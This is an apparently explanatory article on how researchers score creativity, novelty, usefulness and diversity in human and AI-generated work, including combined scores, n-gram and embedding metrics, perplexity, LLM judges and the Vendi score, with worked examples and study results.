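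Adding the two marks ranks ideas in the same order as averaging them, since every total is simply twice the average.

### Products and Simonton's formula

Simonton objects to adding because one quality can then make up for the complete absence of the other. Someone who reinvents the wheel today has a useful idea that isn't new, and someone who builds an aeroplane out of cinder blocks has a new idea that will never leave the runway. Under a sum, both would count as very creative. He multiplies instead:

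C = N × U × S

Here C is creativity, N novelty, U utility and S surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Surprise is low when existing expertise leads straight to the idea, so an idea that any specialist could have worked out scores close to zero even if it is new and useful. Different ideas can also get the same score. If surprise is 0.5, an idea with 0.5 for novelty and 1 for utility scores 0.25, and so does one with 1 for novelty and 0.5 for utility.

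A product favours balance. With two qualities, it equals the square of their average minus the square of half the gap between them. A and B have the same average, but A has the larger gap:

A: 3.5² − 1.5² = 10

B: 3.5² − 0.5² = 12

Simonton's formula multiplies the marks, so it requires scales with a true zero, which a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't have. On that scale, a useless but very novel idea marked 5 for novelty and 1 for usefulness scores 5 × 1 = 5, higher than a modest idea marked 2 for both, which scores 2 × 2 = 4. Converting the marks to run from 0 to 1 reverses the ranking, because the useless idea then scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the modest one scores 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06.

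Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, accept the case for multiplying but argue that plain products are misleadingly low. An idea halfway up both scales gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two qualities varied independently and evenly between 0 and 1, about 85% of ideas would score 0.5 or less. They propose a weighted geometric mean:

C = U^α × O^β, where α + β = 1

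O is originality, which they use interchangeably with novelty. With equal weights, the score is the square root of the product. The halfway idea now gets 0.5, and the ranking of ideas is the same as under the product. Unequal weights can change the ranking, and A overtakes B when novelty's weight is above about 0.58. Kim and Runco suggest choosing weights to suit the field or culture. A researcher who chose them after seeing the ratings could therefore influence which idea ranks first.

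Their formula can include other qualities, such as intentionality. They set intentionality to zero for anything an AI makes by itself, which makes its whole score zero. Work that a person directs keeps its score. If a person and an AI made identical drawings, only the person's would count as creative. An experiment that used this version to compare people with AI would have a predetermined result, because the AI's drawings would score zero however they were rated.

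### The harmonic mean

The harmonic mean lowers the score for an imbalance between novelty and usefulness more than the average or the geometric mean does. For an idea that scores 1 for novelty and 0.1 for usefulness, the average is 0.55, the geometric mean 0.32 and the harmonic mean 0.18. The harmonic mean is never more than twice the lower score.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine the originality and quality of a language model's text into one score. They call this score "novelty", although it is closer to the standard definition of creativity. Originality is the share of the text's n-grams (sequences of n words) that don't appear in the model's training data. Quality is a mark from an LLM judge, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers tested models with public training data on three tasks: finishing stories, writing lines of poetry, and solving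 practical problems with everyday objects.

On the practical problems, a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored higher for "novelty" than a one-billion-parameter model from the same family. The share of new five-word sequences hardly changed, from 0.505 to 0.520, but quality rose from 0.278 to 0.458. The higher score mostly reflected better answers, but a reader who took "novelty" in its ordinary sense would think the answers were more unusual. A revised version of the paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, tested more models and again attributed the gains from larger models to quality.

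The combined score still helps detect nonsense. When Padmakumar and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, originality kept rising, but beyond a certain point quality fell so far that the combined score fell too.

The comparison also depends on the length of the word sequences used to measure originality. On story endings, a model trained to follow instructions scored significantly higher than the dataset's own endings when the sequences were four or five words long, but no differently when they were six. Longer sequences are more often new, which raises originality scores for both and gives quality more influence on the harmonic mean.

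### A minimum standard for usefulness

Another option is to reject ideas below a minimum usefulness and rank the rest by novelty. With a minimum of 2, both ideas pass and A ranks first, but with a minimum of 3, only B is left. This makes sense when usefulness is close to all or nothing, as with a bridge that must carry traffic. It works less well when usefulness is a matter of degree, because a small rating error near the cut-off can eliminate a good idea, and extra usefulness above the cut-off doesn't improve an idea's rank.

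Researchers also combine a minimum requirement with other rules. Kim and Runco describe a system for mathematical tasks in which software first gives zero for utility to any solution that breaks a constraint. The system ranks the remaining solutions by how well they perform, then takes the geometric mean of utility and originality.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* tested minimum scores for both novelty and acceptability, using scores from a language model. Even with both minimums, the model's judgements did not reliably match people's judgements of which ideas were creative, and a cut-off can't correct poor ratings.

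### Factor scores

A factor score takes its weights from the data. Factor analysis assumes that several ratings rise and fall together because they share a hidden cause, called the factor:

rating = loading × factor + error

A rating's loading measures how strongly it is related to the factor. Researchers then estimate a factor score for each work, usually giving more weight to ratings with higher loadings. A high rating on one quality can still make up for a low one on another, but how much depends on correlations in the sample, not on a theory of creativity.

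In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026) used a factor score to compare pictures made by people and AI. Twenty-seven visual artists and 26 other people drew pictures based on abstract shapes. An image model produced pictures from the same shapes, sometimes with a participant's idea in its prompt. Then 255 people rated 1,000 of the pictures for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity, without knowing who or what had made them. The "creativity" score was the single factor behind these five ratings. Artists scored highest, and the AI without human ideas scored lowest. Non-artists and the AI with human ideas did not differ significantly.

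None of the five ratings measures usefulness, unless a drawing counts as useful because people enjoy looking at it. That is a reasonable view of art, but even then only one rating measures originality, and most of the others measure appeal. The factor explained 81.8% of the variance in the human ratings, so people who liked a drawing also tended to find it original, vivid and interesting. This agreement could reflect creativity or just a halo effect, so "general appeal" would be a safer name for the score.

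The single score also hid a difference in originality, where non-artists scored significantly higher than the AI with human ideas. Rondini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate the drawings too, and its loadings differed from the human ones, so the "creativity" score weighted its components somewhat differently for the two kinds of rater.

A factor score computed from novelty and usefulness may not measure creativity at all, because the two often don't rise and fall together. Pichot, Forthmann and colleagues (2024), in *Aiming at Creativity and Ending up with a Range from Low-Hanging Fruits*, note that earlier studies found weak or negative correlations between novelty and value. They also looked for a common cause, and found a factor that rose with value and fell with novelty. An idea could therefore score higher on this factor partly because it is less novel. The standard definition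 treats novelty and usefulness as ingredients of creativity, and ingredients don't have to be correlated.

### A design study in which only some ratings rose

In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, mostly novice designers, to make social media advertisements for a university research group. Each person had 25 minutes with ChatGPT and 25 minutes without AI, and half used ChatGPT first. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, and 155 online volunteers then rated 105 designs without knowing which involved AI. The table gives the estimated effect of AI on each rating.

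| Rating | Clients | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Weird | 1.30 | 0.66 |
| Visually appealing | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.45 |
| Useful | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

If Fu and colleagues had collected only the creativity rating, they would have reported a clear benefit from AI. The average of the volunteers' weirdness and usefulness ratings would also have risen, by half as much as weirdness, but it would not have shown that the whole increase came from weirdness. A simple average of the clients' ratings would have been misleading too, because they rated usefulness on an 11-point scale and everything else on a 7-point scale.

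The clients' comments may explain why usefulness did not improve. The clients liked the bright colours and eye-catching compositions, but found some AI-assisted designs too busy or their text illegible. A research group that wants people to visit its website would need to know this before choosing an advertisement.

"Weird" is a questionable measure of novelty because it can also be a complaint. The usefulness ratings were only predictions, since clients estimated how well an advertisement would perform and volunteers said whether they would click on it. Real clicks might have given a different result, as Fu and colleagues cite a field study in which banner advertisements made by AI got more clicks than ones made by people.

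### One score or several?

A combined score lets people rank ideas when one is more novel and another is more useful. A jury with only one prize to award needs such a ranking. A combined score can also show whether the same ideas are both novel and useful, which separate group averages for novelty and usefulness can't.

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures creativity by multiplying novelty by usefulness. Five people rated 4,541 ideas from teams of language models and 341 from human teams. The human ideas averaged 0.309 for novelty and 0.569 for usefulness. If the two had been unrelated, the average product would have been 0.309 × 0.569 = 0.176. It was 0.151 because the more novel human ideas tended to be less useful. The AI teams' average product was 0.297, closer to the expected 0.310, so part of their lead came from a weaker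 trade-off between novelty and usefulness.

But the product of novelty and usefulness also makes the AI teams' advantage look broader than it was. They led by 1.50 standard deviations on the product and 1.29 on novelty, but only 0.08 on usefulness, a difference well within chance. Hu and colleagues also tested AI teams in which each agent had a different persona. These teams scored lower on novelty than teams without personas (0.480 versus 0.541) but higher on usefulness (0.585 versus 0.534). Their scores on the product were almost the same (0.267 versus 0.269), so anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that personas made no difference.

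*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) similarly found that pairs of AI models with identical roles had more novel ideas than human pairs in all three tasks, but more useful ideas in only one.

*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), which tests whether personas make language models' ideas more varied, reports utility separately to make such trade-offs visible. Researchers who need a single score can choose the rule for combining the ratings before they see the results, and still publish both ratings for every idea. Readers can then apply a rule that suits their own decision. They couldn't do this with only the product of the ratings, because 12 could mean 3 for novelty and 4 for usefulness, or the reverse.

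## How do computers score the novelty of a single work?

Every rule for combining novelty with usefulness needs a novelty score. People can provide one, but a language model writes stories much faster than a panel can rate them, so researchers often compute the score. They count how many people gave the same answer, measure distances between embeddings, search a large body of text for the work's word sequences, calculate how well a language model predicts the work, or ask a language model for a rating. These methods compare the work with different things, and researchers use "originality", "novelty" and "creativity" inconsistently for the results.

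### Counting how few people gave the same answer

The simplest method treats originality as rarity. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, trace this definition to the creativity tests that the psychologist E. Paul Torrance published in 1966. In its basic form,

originality = 1 − (people who gave the answer / people in the sample)

Eight of the ten people in the brick case wrote "doorstop", so that answer scores 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. The knife and soup answers each score 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The reference set is other people's answers to the same task, and researchers usually call the result originality.

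The score depends on the size of the sample. An answer that only one person gives scores 0.9 in a group of ten and 0.999 in a group of a thousand. Someone also has to decide which answers count as the same. If one of the eight had written "prop a gate open", a strict coder would treat it as a new answer and give it 0.9, while a lenient one would count it as a doorstop and give it 0.2.

Counting doesn't work for longer texts. No two people write the same story, so every story would get the top score.

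### Distance from the prompt or from earlier work

Embeddings get around this problem because they make similarity a matter of degree. Researchers measure how far a work lies either from the prompt or from the most similar work in a reference set:

distance from the prompt = 1 − similarity(answer, prompt)

distance from the nearest earlier work = the smallest value of 1 − similarity(answer, earlier work)

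*Breaking Homogeneity*, which tests language models on the Alternate Uses Task, defines both versions and calls both originality. Its reference set for the second formula is a list of common uses for the object. In *Artificial Creativity*, Chávez-Autor (2025) uses the second formula with a reference set of texts that researchers choose before the experiment, and calls the result novelty.

The two formulas can disagree about the same answer. In this example, the embeddings are still (4, 3) for "doorstop", (3, 4) for "bookend" and (−3, 4) for "soup". The embedding for "brick" is (5, 0), and "doorstop" is the only common use on the list.

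| Answer | Distance from "brick" | Distance from the nearest common use |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bookend | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Soup | 1.6 | 1 |

"Bookend" is twice as far from the prompt as "doorstop", so it looks fairly original by the first measure, but almost identical to a very common answer by the second.

Another difficulty with distance from the prompt is that closeness to the prompt can also count as a strength. Patel (2026), in *Measuring Constructive Creativity in AI-Augmented Work*, measures "alignment", or how well a proposed word fits the task, by the word's average cosine similarity to the target words. With "brick" as the target, "soup" has a similarity of −0.6, which would count as a poor fit under Patel's measure but as high originality under the first formula in *Breaking Homogeneity*. Either reading is reasonable, but a researcher who used both would be reporting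 one measurement twice with the sign reversed.

Nonsense also gets high novelty scores. In one condition of *Breaking Homogeneity*, the researchers told a language model to answer as a person whose description was partly gibberish. The model then suggested uses containing invented words, such as "shield from nasnorn rain". These words raised every distance score, although the idea was only to keep off the rain, so the researchers deleted them before calculating the distances.

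Even without invented words, distance only weakly predicts what people find original. Patel cites a 2023 study by Peter Organisciak and colleagues in which scores based on semantic distance (difference in meaning, calculated from embeddings) correlated with human originality ratings at only 0.12 to 0.26. Squaring these figures shows that distance accounted for about 1% to 7% of the variation in the ratings.

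### Word sequences that appear nowhere else

Another approach checks how many of a text's n-grams, or word sequences, appear in a large collection of documents:

n-gram novelty = n-grams that are absent from the collection / all n-grams in the text

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, search for four-word sequences in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They call the resulting share novelty, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues call the same kind of share originality.

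The sentence "She scoured the knives with brick dust" contains four sequences of four words. If only "She scoured the knives" appears in the collection, the other three are new and the sentence scores 3/4 = 0.75.

The Creativity Index, which Lu and colleagues developed, counts words instead of sequences. It works in three steps:

1. Choose a minimum length L and find every sequence of at least L words that also appears in the collection.
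2. Calculate the share of the text's words that lie outside all of these matches. This share is called L-uniqueness.
3. Repeat for a range of lengths and add up the shares. Some researchers average them instead, which keeps the index between 0 and 1.

In the knife sentence, the one match covers four of the seven words, so L-uniqueness is 3/7 = 0.43 when L is 4. No five-word sequence matches, so L-uniqueness is 1 when L is 5. The average over both lengths is 0.71. For the same sentence and collection, n-gram novelty at four words was 0.75, compared with 0.43 here.

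Lu and colleagues say they measure originality, or "linguistic creativity", and use a reference set of 900 million web documents. They compared passages from books, popular modern poems and famous speeches with texts that language models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 wrote from the opening sentence of a human text. The index was higher for the human texts, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. When they also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%. So some of the models' longer sequences had new wording but familiar content.

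Passages by famous authors are already on the web, so they would match themselves and score zero. To prevent this, the researchers removed documents that copied, quoted or cited the human text. But the collection still contained writing from long after authors such as Hemingway and Dickens. If later writers happened to use one of Dickens's phrases, his score would go down even though he used it first. The index therefore measures how unusual his wording is compared with today's web, not how far he departed from earlier literature.

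Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" also made no significant difference to the index. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, however, the average distance from common uses rose from 10.79 to 17.15 when the prompt explained what counts as a creative use. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results are what we would expect if such instructions change a model's ideas more than its phrasing.

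Unusual phrasing is not a reliable sign of unusual ideas, though some researchers have treated it as one. Unusual wording can hide an unoriginal plot, and a scientist can explain a new idea in the standard phrases of the field. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* quotes a 2016 study by Scott Crossley and colleagues, who defined originality as "how different an individual's ideas are from others' ideas" but expected it to show up as unique n-grams.

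### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity summarises how improbable the model found the words that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ is the probability of the second, and N is the number of words. If a three-word text has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. A text also has a perplexity of 4 if each of its words was one of four equally likely options. Replacing the last word of the three-word text with one that has a probability of 1/1000 raises the perplexity to 20.

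The calculation treats the replacement the same way whether it is a brilliant image or a typing error. According to *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, some researchers use perplexity as a sign of surprise, diversity or creativity, but engineers originally used it to measure fluency, where lower values are better. A high score could therefore mean that a text is creative or that it is badly written.

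Perplexity compares a work indirectly with the text the scoring model learned from. Wang and colleagues point out that it also depends on how well the model learned each part of that text. A model that learned little from legal documents would assign high perplexity to an ordinary contract. When the researchers replaced n-gram novelty with perplexity in the analysis described below, perplexity had almost no relationship with people's preferences, and the direction of that relationship varied between models and datasets.

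### LLM judges

An LLM judge has no explicit reference set and relies on what it learned in training. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* asked models to rate the originality of film plots from 1 ("highly predictable or derivative") to 5. There was no way to check which earlier plots the models compared each new one with, or whether they made any comparison.

Some models used as judges are trained further on works that people have already rated, until their scores come close to the human ones. In the study by Organisciak and colleagues that Patel cites, the scores from these models had a correlation of 0.81 with human originality ratings, far higher than semantic distance scores did. Such a model learns to reward whatever the raters rewarded, including humour if their scoring guide counted it towards originality.

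*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined what counts as creativity for model judges without this training. Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use to judge whether an idea is creative, including novelty, usefulness, how enjoyable the idea is, and contextual matters such as whether it comes from a well-known brand. Lyu and colleagues asked six models to rate the importance of each standard, and counted a standard if its average rating was clearly above the midpoint of the scale.

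Averaged together, the models applied 17 of the 26. All the standards related to novelty were among them, mostly at the top of the list, while only some of those related to usefulness were. Four of the five contextual standards fell short. The models also differed from one another:

| Model | Standards applied, out of 26 | Correlation with human creativity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 0.52 |
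| Grok 4 Fast | 20 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 14 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 0.41 |

The correlations come from a second study, in which the models and three trained people rated 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. Ratings from the models with broader standards agreed more closely with the people's ratings. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that the standards shape the ratings, but six models are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in general ability. They also acknowledge that a model's stated standards may differ from those that determine its ratings.

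Their third study provides stronger evidence because it tested one standard at a time by experiment. People and models rated descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions had an extra sentence about the product's context, which raised people's creativity ratings by an average of 0.18 points but barely changed the models' ratings (0.01 points). The difference between people and models was clearest for sentences about a prestigious brand, a mass market or fashion, and was not significant for sentences about social approval or credibility.

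Whether ignoring the brand name is a flaw in the models depends on the purpose of the rating. A brand name doesn't make a product newer, so a researcher measuring novelty should prefer a judge that ignores it. But a company predicting which product customers will call creative has reason to prefer a judge that takes the brand into account. In both cases, a "creativity" score from these models is mostly a judgement of novelty, much like the human ratings on the Alternate Uses Task.

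### Two measures called originality

*Breaking Homogeneity* uses the name "originality" for two of these methods, an embedding distance and an LLM judge's rating of how far a use departs from the typical ones. The paper's main claim about originality, a 26.1% increase when the model answered as a varied set of people, refers to the embedding distance. The average distance from the nearest common use rose from 10.79 to 13.61.

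The 26.1% rise in originality is a rise in distances that have no natural unit or upper limit, so it doesn't mean that anyone would find the answers a quarter more original. The paper also reports a judge's rating of overall creativity, which rose by 13.9%, from 2.72 to 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. That makes it more plausible that the answers improved in some way, but it doesn't show how much higher a judge would have rated their originality.

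The two measures also fail in different ways. A strange word can raise an embedding distance, as with the rain shield, while a judge can recognise the familiar idea behind it. But a judge's score may change when the same work is scored again, whereas the distance stays the same. The researchers compared their judge, the language model Qwen3.6-27B, with two people who had rated 139 valid answers. The judge's originality ratings correlated with the people's average at 0.64, close to the 0.67 between the two people. For surprise, the correlation was only 0.57, compared with 0.84 between the people, so the judge's surprise scores deserve less trust than its originality scores.

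The same paper also uses two names for one formula, which measures the distance from the nearest common use. The researchers call this distance "originality" when they evaluate answers and "novelty" when they select personas that produce unusual answers. A reader who searched the paper for one word would find two measures and miss one of the places where the researchers use this distance.

### Four metrics on the same texts

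*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* compared four metrics: the Creativity Index, perplexity, an LLM judge and syntactic templates. A syntactic template is a common pattern of parts of speech, such as article, noun, verb, article, adjective, noun. A text with fewer of these templates counts as more creative. The researchers assembled a "creative" and an "uncreative" set of texts in each of three domains and checked whether each metric could separate the two sets.

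- In creative writing, the creative set was 150 film plots by people and the uncreative set was 150 plots by language models.
- In problem-solving, the creative set was 573 unconventional ways of using everyday objects to solve a problem. Language models wrote conventional counterparts for the uncreative set.
- In research, the creative set was the introductions of 513 papers that a machine learning conference accepted in 2024. The uncreative set was 513 introductions from rejected papers with similar scores for soundness and presentation.

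The table gives the result for the creative set first and the uncreative set second.

| Metric | Creative writing | Problem-solving | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template (lower is more creative) | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| LLM judge | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

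No metric separated the creative texts from the uncreative ones in all three domains. The Creativity Index separated them clearly in writing but failed to in the other two domains. Perplexity was slightly higher for the uncreative texts in two domains, and the scores of the two sets overlapped heavily in all three. In problem-solving, the template measure scored the uncreative texts as more creative. The judge gave the creative texts higher marks in writing and problem-solving but did not distinguish accepted from rejected papers.

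The Creativity Index's success in writing is hard to interpret because every "creative" plot was by a person and every "uncreative" one was by a language model. Any metric that detects AI-written text would pass this test, even if it did not measure creativity. Lu and colleagues also used the index to detect AI-written text, and it outperformed the strongest trained detector they tested in five of six domains. The gap between 0.72 and 0.53 could therefore reflect the plots' creativity, their origin or both.

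The researchers had evidence for the labels. Annotators compared 100 pairs of plots, one by a person and one by a model, and judged the human plot more creative in 88. This supports the labels on average, but it doesn't separate creativity from authorship. A better test would compare more and less creative plots written only by people, then do the same for plots written by AI. The distinction matters for studies of AI-assisted writing because a metric that responds to AI phrasing would lower a story's score whenever its author pasted in a chatbot's sentence, however inventive the plot.

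The choice of texts may also have widened the gap. The human set left out plots of well-known films, which would have been more likely to match documents on the web. The language models may have been trained on documents much like those in the reference set, which would make their phrases more likely to match.

The problem-solving test was different because the researchers had rephrased both sets of solutions in a consistent style, which removed most of the differences in wording that the index could pick up. The scores of 0.76 and 0.75 therefore show that the index can miss a difference in ideas when the wording is similar, but not that it is a poor measure of unusual wording.

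In a smaller comparison, the researchers scored summaries of the same films from three websites. The average Creativity Index was 0.72 for the summaries from Wikipedia, and 0.66 and 0.65 for those from two spoiler sites. The share of summaries with a common template ranged from 5% to 85%. Because the summaries described the same plots, these differences must come from the writing.

The index also depends on technical settings. These are the scores for the human and AI plots with two reference collections and two ranges of sequence lengths:

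| Reference collection | 5 to 7 words | 5 to 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of Dolma | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.87 / 0.78 |
| Part of the Pile | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.92 / 0.87 |

The gap is 0.19 in the top left cell and 0.05 in the bottom right. Longer sequences rarely match anything, so including them pushes all the scores towards 1. A researcher who compared a human score from one collection with an AI score from the other could even find them equal.

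The researchers also tried to measure ideas directly. They had a language model extract five core concepts from each text, then averaged the distances between those concepts and called the result a Semantic Novelty Score. It didn't reliably separate the sets either. Both kinds of problem-solving solution, for example, scored 0.402. The name is also questionable, since the score compares a text's concepts with one another, not with earlier work. It measures a text's range, so a text covering five unrelated clichés would score well.

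### How consistent are LLM judges?

The judge had the best averages of the four metrics in the comparison, but its individual decisions were unreliable. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the same 20 problem-solving cases three times. It reached the same verdict all three times in only 40% of cases, and was both consistent and correct in about 15%. Twenty cases is a small sample and newer models may do better, but a researcher can easily check a judge's consistency by running it more than once.

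Asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" also produced contradictory answers for about a fifth of the solutions. The judge's strictness also explains why requiring minimum scores for both novelty and acceptability failed in the writing test, where only 3 of the 150 human plots, and none of the AI plots, scored at least 4 out of 5 for both originality and logic.

For the research papers, the judge's scores for contribution correlated with the human reviewers' scores at 0.16, and the best result from any model was 0.23. These correlations are far below the 0.81 for models trained on human ratings of short answers, and below the 0.41 to 0.52 that Lyu and colleagues found for practical ideas. Judging whether a research contribution is new requires knowledge of the field, and the judge was given only the introduction. High agreement with people on short answers,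 such as uses for a brick, is therefore not a good reason to trust a judge's scores for scientific papers.

### Choosing what to compare a work with

Wang and colleagues reviewed 82 papers on the creativity of language models and classified their methods along nine dimensions. Four describe the task, for example whether it involves writing or problem-solving. The other five describe the metric, including who or what judges the work and whether the metric applies to single words, sentences or whole texts.

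One of the five is the reference source, for which Wang and colleagues list seven options. A work can be compared with the model's other outputs or training text, or with what one person, one language model, a group of people or a group of models knows. The seventh option is everything people have made in history. They call this an imaginary setting, and databases on the scale of the internet or a large library can only approximate it. Existing metrics can show that a search of a particular collection found nothing similar, but they can't establish that a work is H-creative in Boden's terms.

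Studies of novelty can reach opposite conclusions depending on what they compare a model's output with. The review notes that studies comparing output with web text report that novelty rises with model size, while studies comparing a model's responses with one another report that it falls. A larger model may well write sentences that appear nowhere on the web and still give much the same answer each time.

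Wang and colleagues propose that creativity benchmarks have something in common despite these differences: they test models on uncommon material. A reference distribution describes how common each combination of prompt and response is in a chosen body of text:

P(prompt, response) = P(prompt) × P(response given the prompt)

A combination of prompt and response can be rare because the prompt is unusual, because the response is an unusual reply to an ordinary prompt, or both. The researchers can't directly calculate how likely a prompt or response is, so they estimate rarity from the share of four-word sequences that don't appear in the Pile. In a comparison of 15 benchmarks, those designed to test creativity had rarer prompts, responses or both than standard benchmarks on similar tasks.

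They then asked whether performance on rare material matches human preference. They divided the prompts in a creative writing benchmark into five groups, from the most common material to the rarest, and ranked language models by the quality of their responses within each group. A separate model trained on human preferences scored the quality. They compared each ranking with the creative writing ranking from LM Arena, a website where people choose between two models' responses.

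To compare rankings, they used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.06 and 0.15 in the three groups with the most common material, and 0.39 and 0.33 in the two with the rarest. A tau of 0.39 means the rankings agreed on about 70% of pairs, compared with 53% for a tau of 0.06.

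This result shows that the models which write well on uncommon material tend to be the ones people prefer for creative writing. It doesn't show that people prefer novel writing, because novelty only determined which group a prompt belonged to, and the models were ranked by quality.

The pattern also varied across six further benchmarks. Agreement was higher for the rarest group than for the most common group on three, equal on one and lower on two. Across eight writing benchmarks, agreement with human preference was slightly higher on those with rarer material, but this relationship could easily be due to chance (correlation of 0.26, p = 0.53).

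General ability may explain much of this agreement. LM Arena's creative writing ranking correlates at 0.94 with its overall ranking, so people largely prefer the same models for creative writing as they do overall. Wang and colleagues found a similar rise in agreement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with correct answers, where tau was 0.10 for the most common material and reached 0.40 in the second-rarest group. These questions don't test creative writing, but a more capable model is likely to be better at both. The researchers accept that they can't separate creativity from general ability, and argue that separating them completely would be wrong because creativity requires quality.

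They chose the Pile as a broad reference for general users and suggest that a test for scientists should use literature from their field. A phrase that is common among chemists may be absent from a collection of novels.

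## How is the diversity of a set of works measured?

Diversity is a property of a whole set of works, so it can't be rated one work at a time. A novelty score describes a single work, even when it is calculated by comparing that work with millions of documents. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, point out that a population can contain one outlier and ninety-nine near-duplicates. Such a population isn't diverse, even though the outlier is very unusual.

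### Whose works are in the set?

Diversity can be measured within one person's works. Older creativity tests score this as flexibility, the number of categories a person's ideas cover. In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to make posters with ChatGPT and with HAICo, a system that suggests ideas from distant fields before it draws anything. The average embedding distance between the posters a person kept was 0.36 with ChatGPT and 0.48 with HAICo. These averages exclude three people who kept only one poster from each system, because measuring distance requires at least two. They also don't measure how much the posters differed between people.

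To find out whether different people's works resemble one another, researchers need a set of all the works from one condition of an experiment, preferably with one work per person. If each person contributes several works, the diversity score also reflects differences among that person's own works.

The set can also be several answers from one model to the same prompt, as in Chávez-Autor's definition of diversity. This measures how repetitive the model is, but not what people do with its answers.

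### Counting ideas and comparing pairs

The three uses for a brick from the earlier examples show how the main measures work. Their embeddings, scaled to length 1, are (0.8, 0.6) for "doorstop", (0.6, 0.8) for "bookend" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "soup". The cosine similarity is 0.96 for doorstop and bookend, 0.28 for bookend and soup, and 0 for doorstop and soup.

The simplest measure is the number of distinct ideas, which depends on how similar ideas are grouped. If a set of three ideas includes doorstop and bookend, the count is 3 when a coder keeps those two separate and 2 when the coder groups them as ways of holding things in place. For larger sets, clustering software can do the grouping. Boussioux and colleagues ran it on 73 websites that students had built with AI and got 3 to 12 clusters, depending on the settings.

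Mean pairwise distance avoids this decision by averaging over all pairs:

mean pairwise distance = (0.04 + 0.72 + 1) / 3 = 0.59

Many papers report the mean pairwise similarity instead, which is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41.

Other researchers compare each work's embedding with the average embedding of the other works. For doorstop, the average of the bookend and soup embeddings is (0, 0.8), and its similarity to doorstop is 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.88 for bookend and 0.14 for soup, so the mean similarity is 0.54.

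Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, calculate each text's average similarity to the others. The description is very similar to that of the measure above, but the result is different. For doorstop, it is (0.96 + 0) / 2 = 0.48, not 0.6. Averaged over the whole set, it equals the mean pairwise similarity of 0.41.

### The square-root relation

There is an exact relation between the two scales if every embedding has length 1 and the average covers the full set, including the work itself. Call the embeddings x₁ to xₙ and their average m. If the pairs include each work paired with itself, then

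mean pairwise similarity = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ) = m · m = |m|²

mean similarity to the average = (1/n) × Σᵢ (xᵢ · m) / |m| = (m · m) / |m| = |m|

The second figure is the square root of the first. For the three brick uses, the figures are 0.61 and √0.61 = 0.78.

A mean pairwise similarity of 0.64 therefore becomes 0.80 on the other scale for the same works. The size of a change also depends on the scale. A rise from 0.64 to 0.81 on the pairwise scale is a smaller rise on the other, from 0.80 to 0.90. For very dissimilar works, the pairwise rise is the smaller one, so a rise from 0.04 to 0.09 becomes a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. Readers need to know which scale each paper used before they can compare a similarity of 0.7 in one with 0.7 in another.

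### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) expresses diversity as an effective number. A set with a score of 5 is as diverse as five completely dissimilar items. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put the similarities between all n works in a square table, with 1 for each work paired with itself, and divide every entry by n.
2. Find the table's eigenvalues, written λ. They add up to 1 and show how far the works spread out in independent directions.
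3. Calculate exp(−Σ λ ln λ), leaving out any λ that is zero.

The eigenvalues for the three brick uses are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives a score of 1.89. Doorstop and bookend are nearly the same, so the set is about as diverse as two unrelated ideas. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) contrasts the score's range, from 1 to n, with the fixed range of mean pairwise distance.

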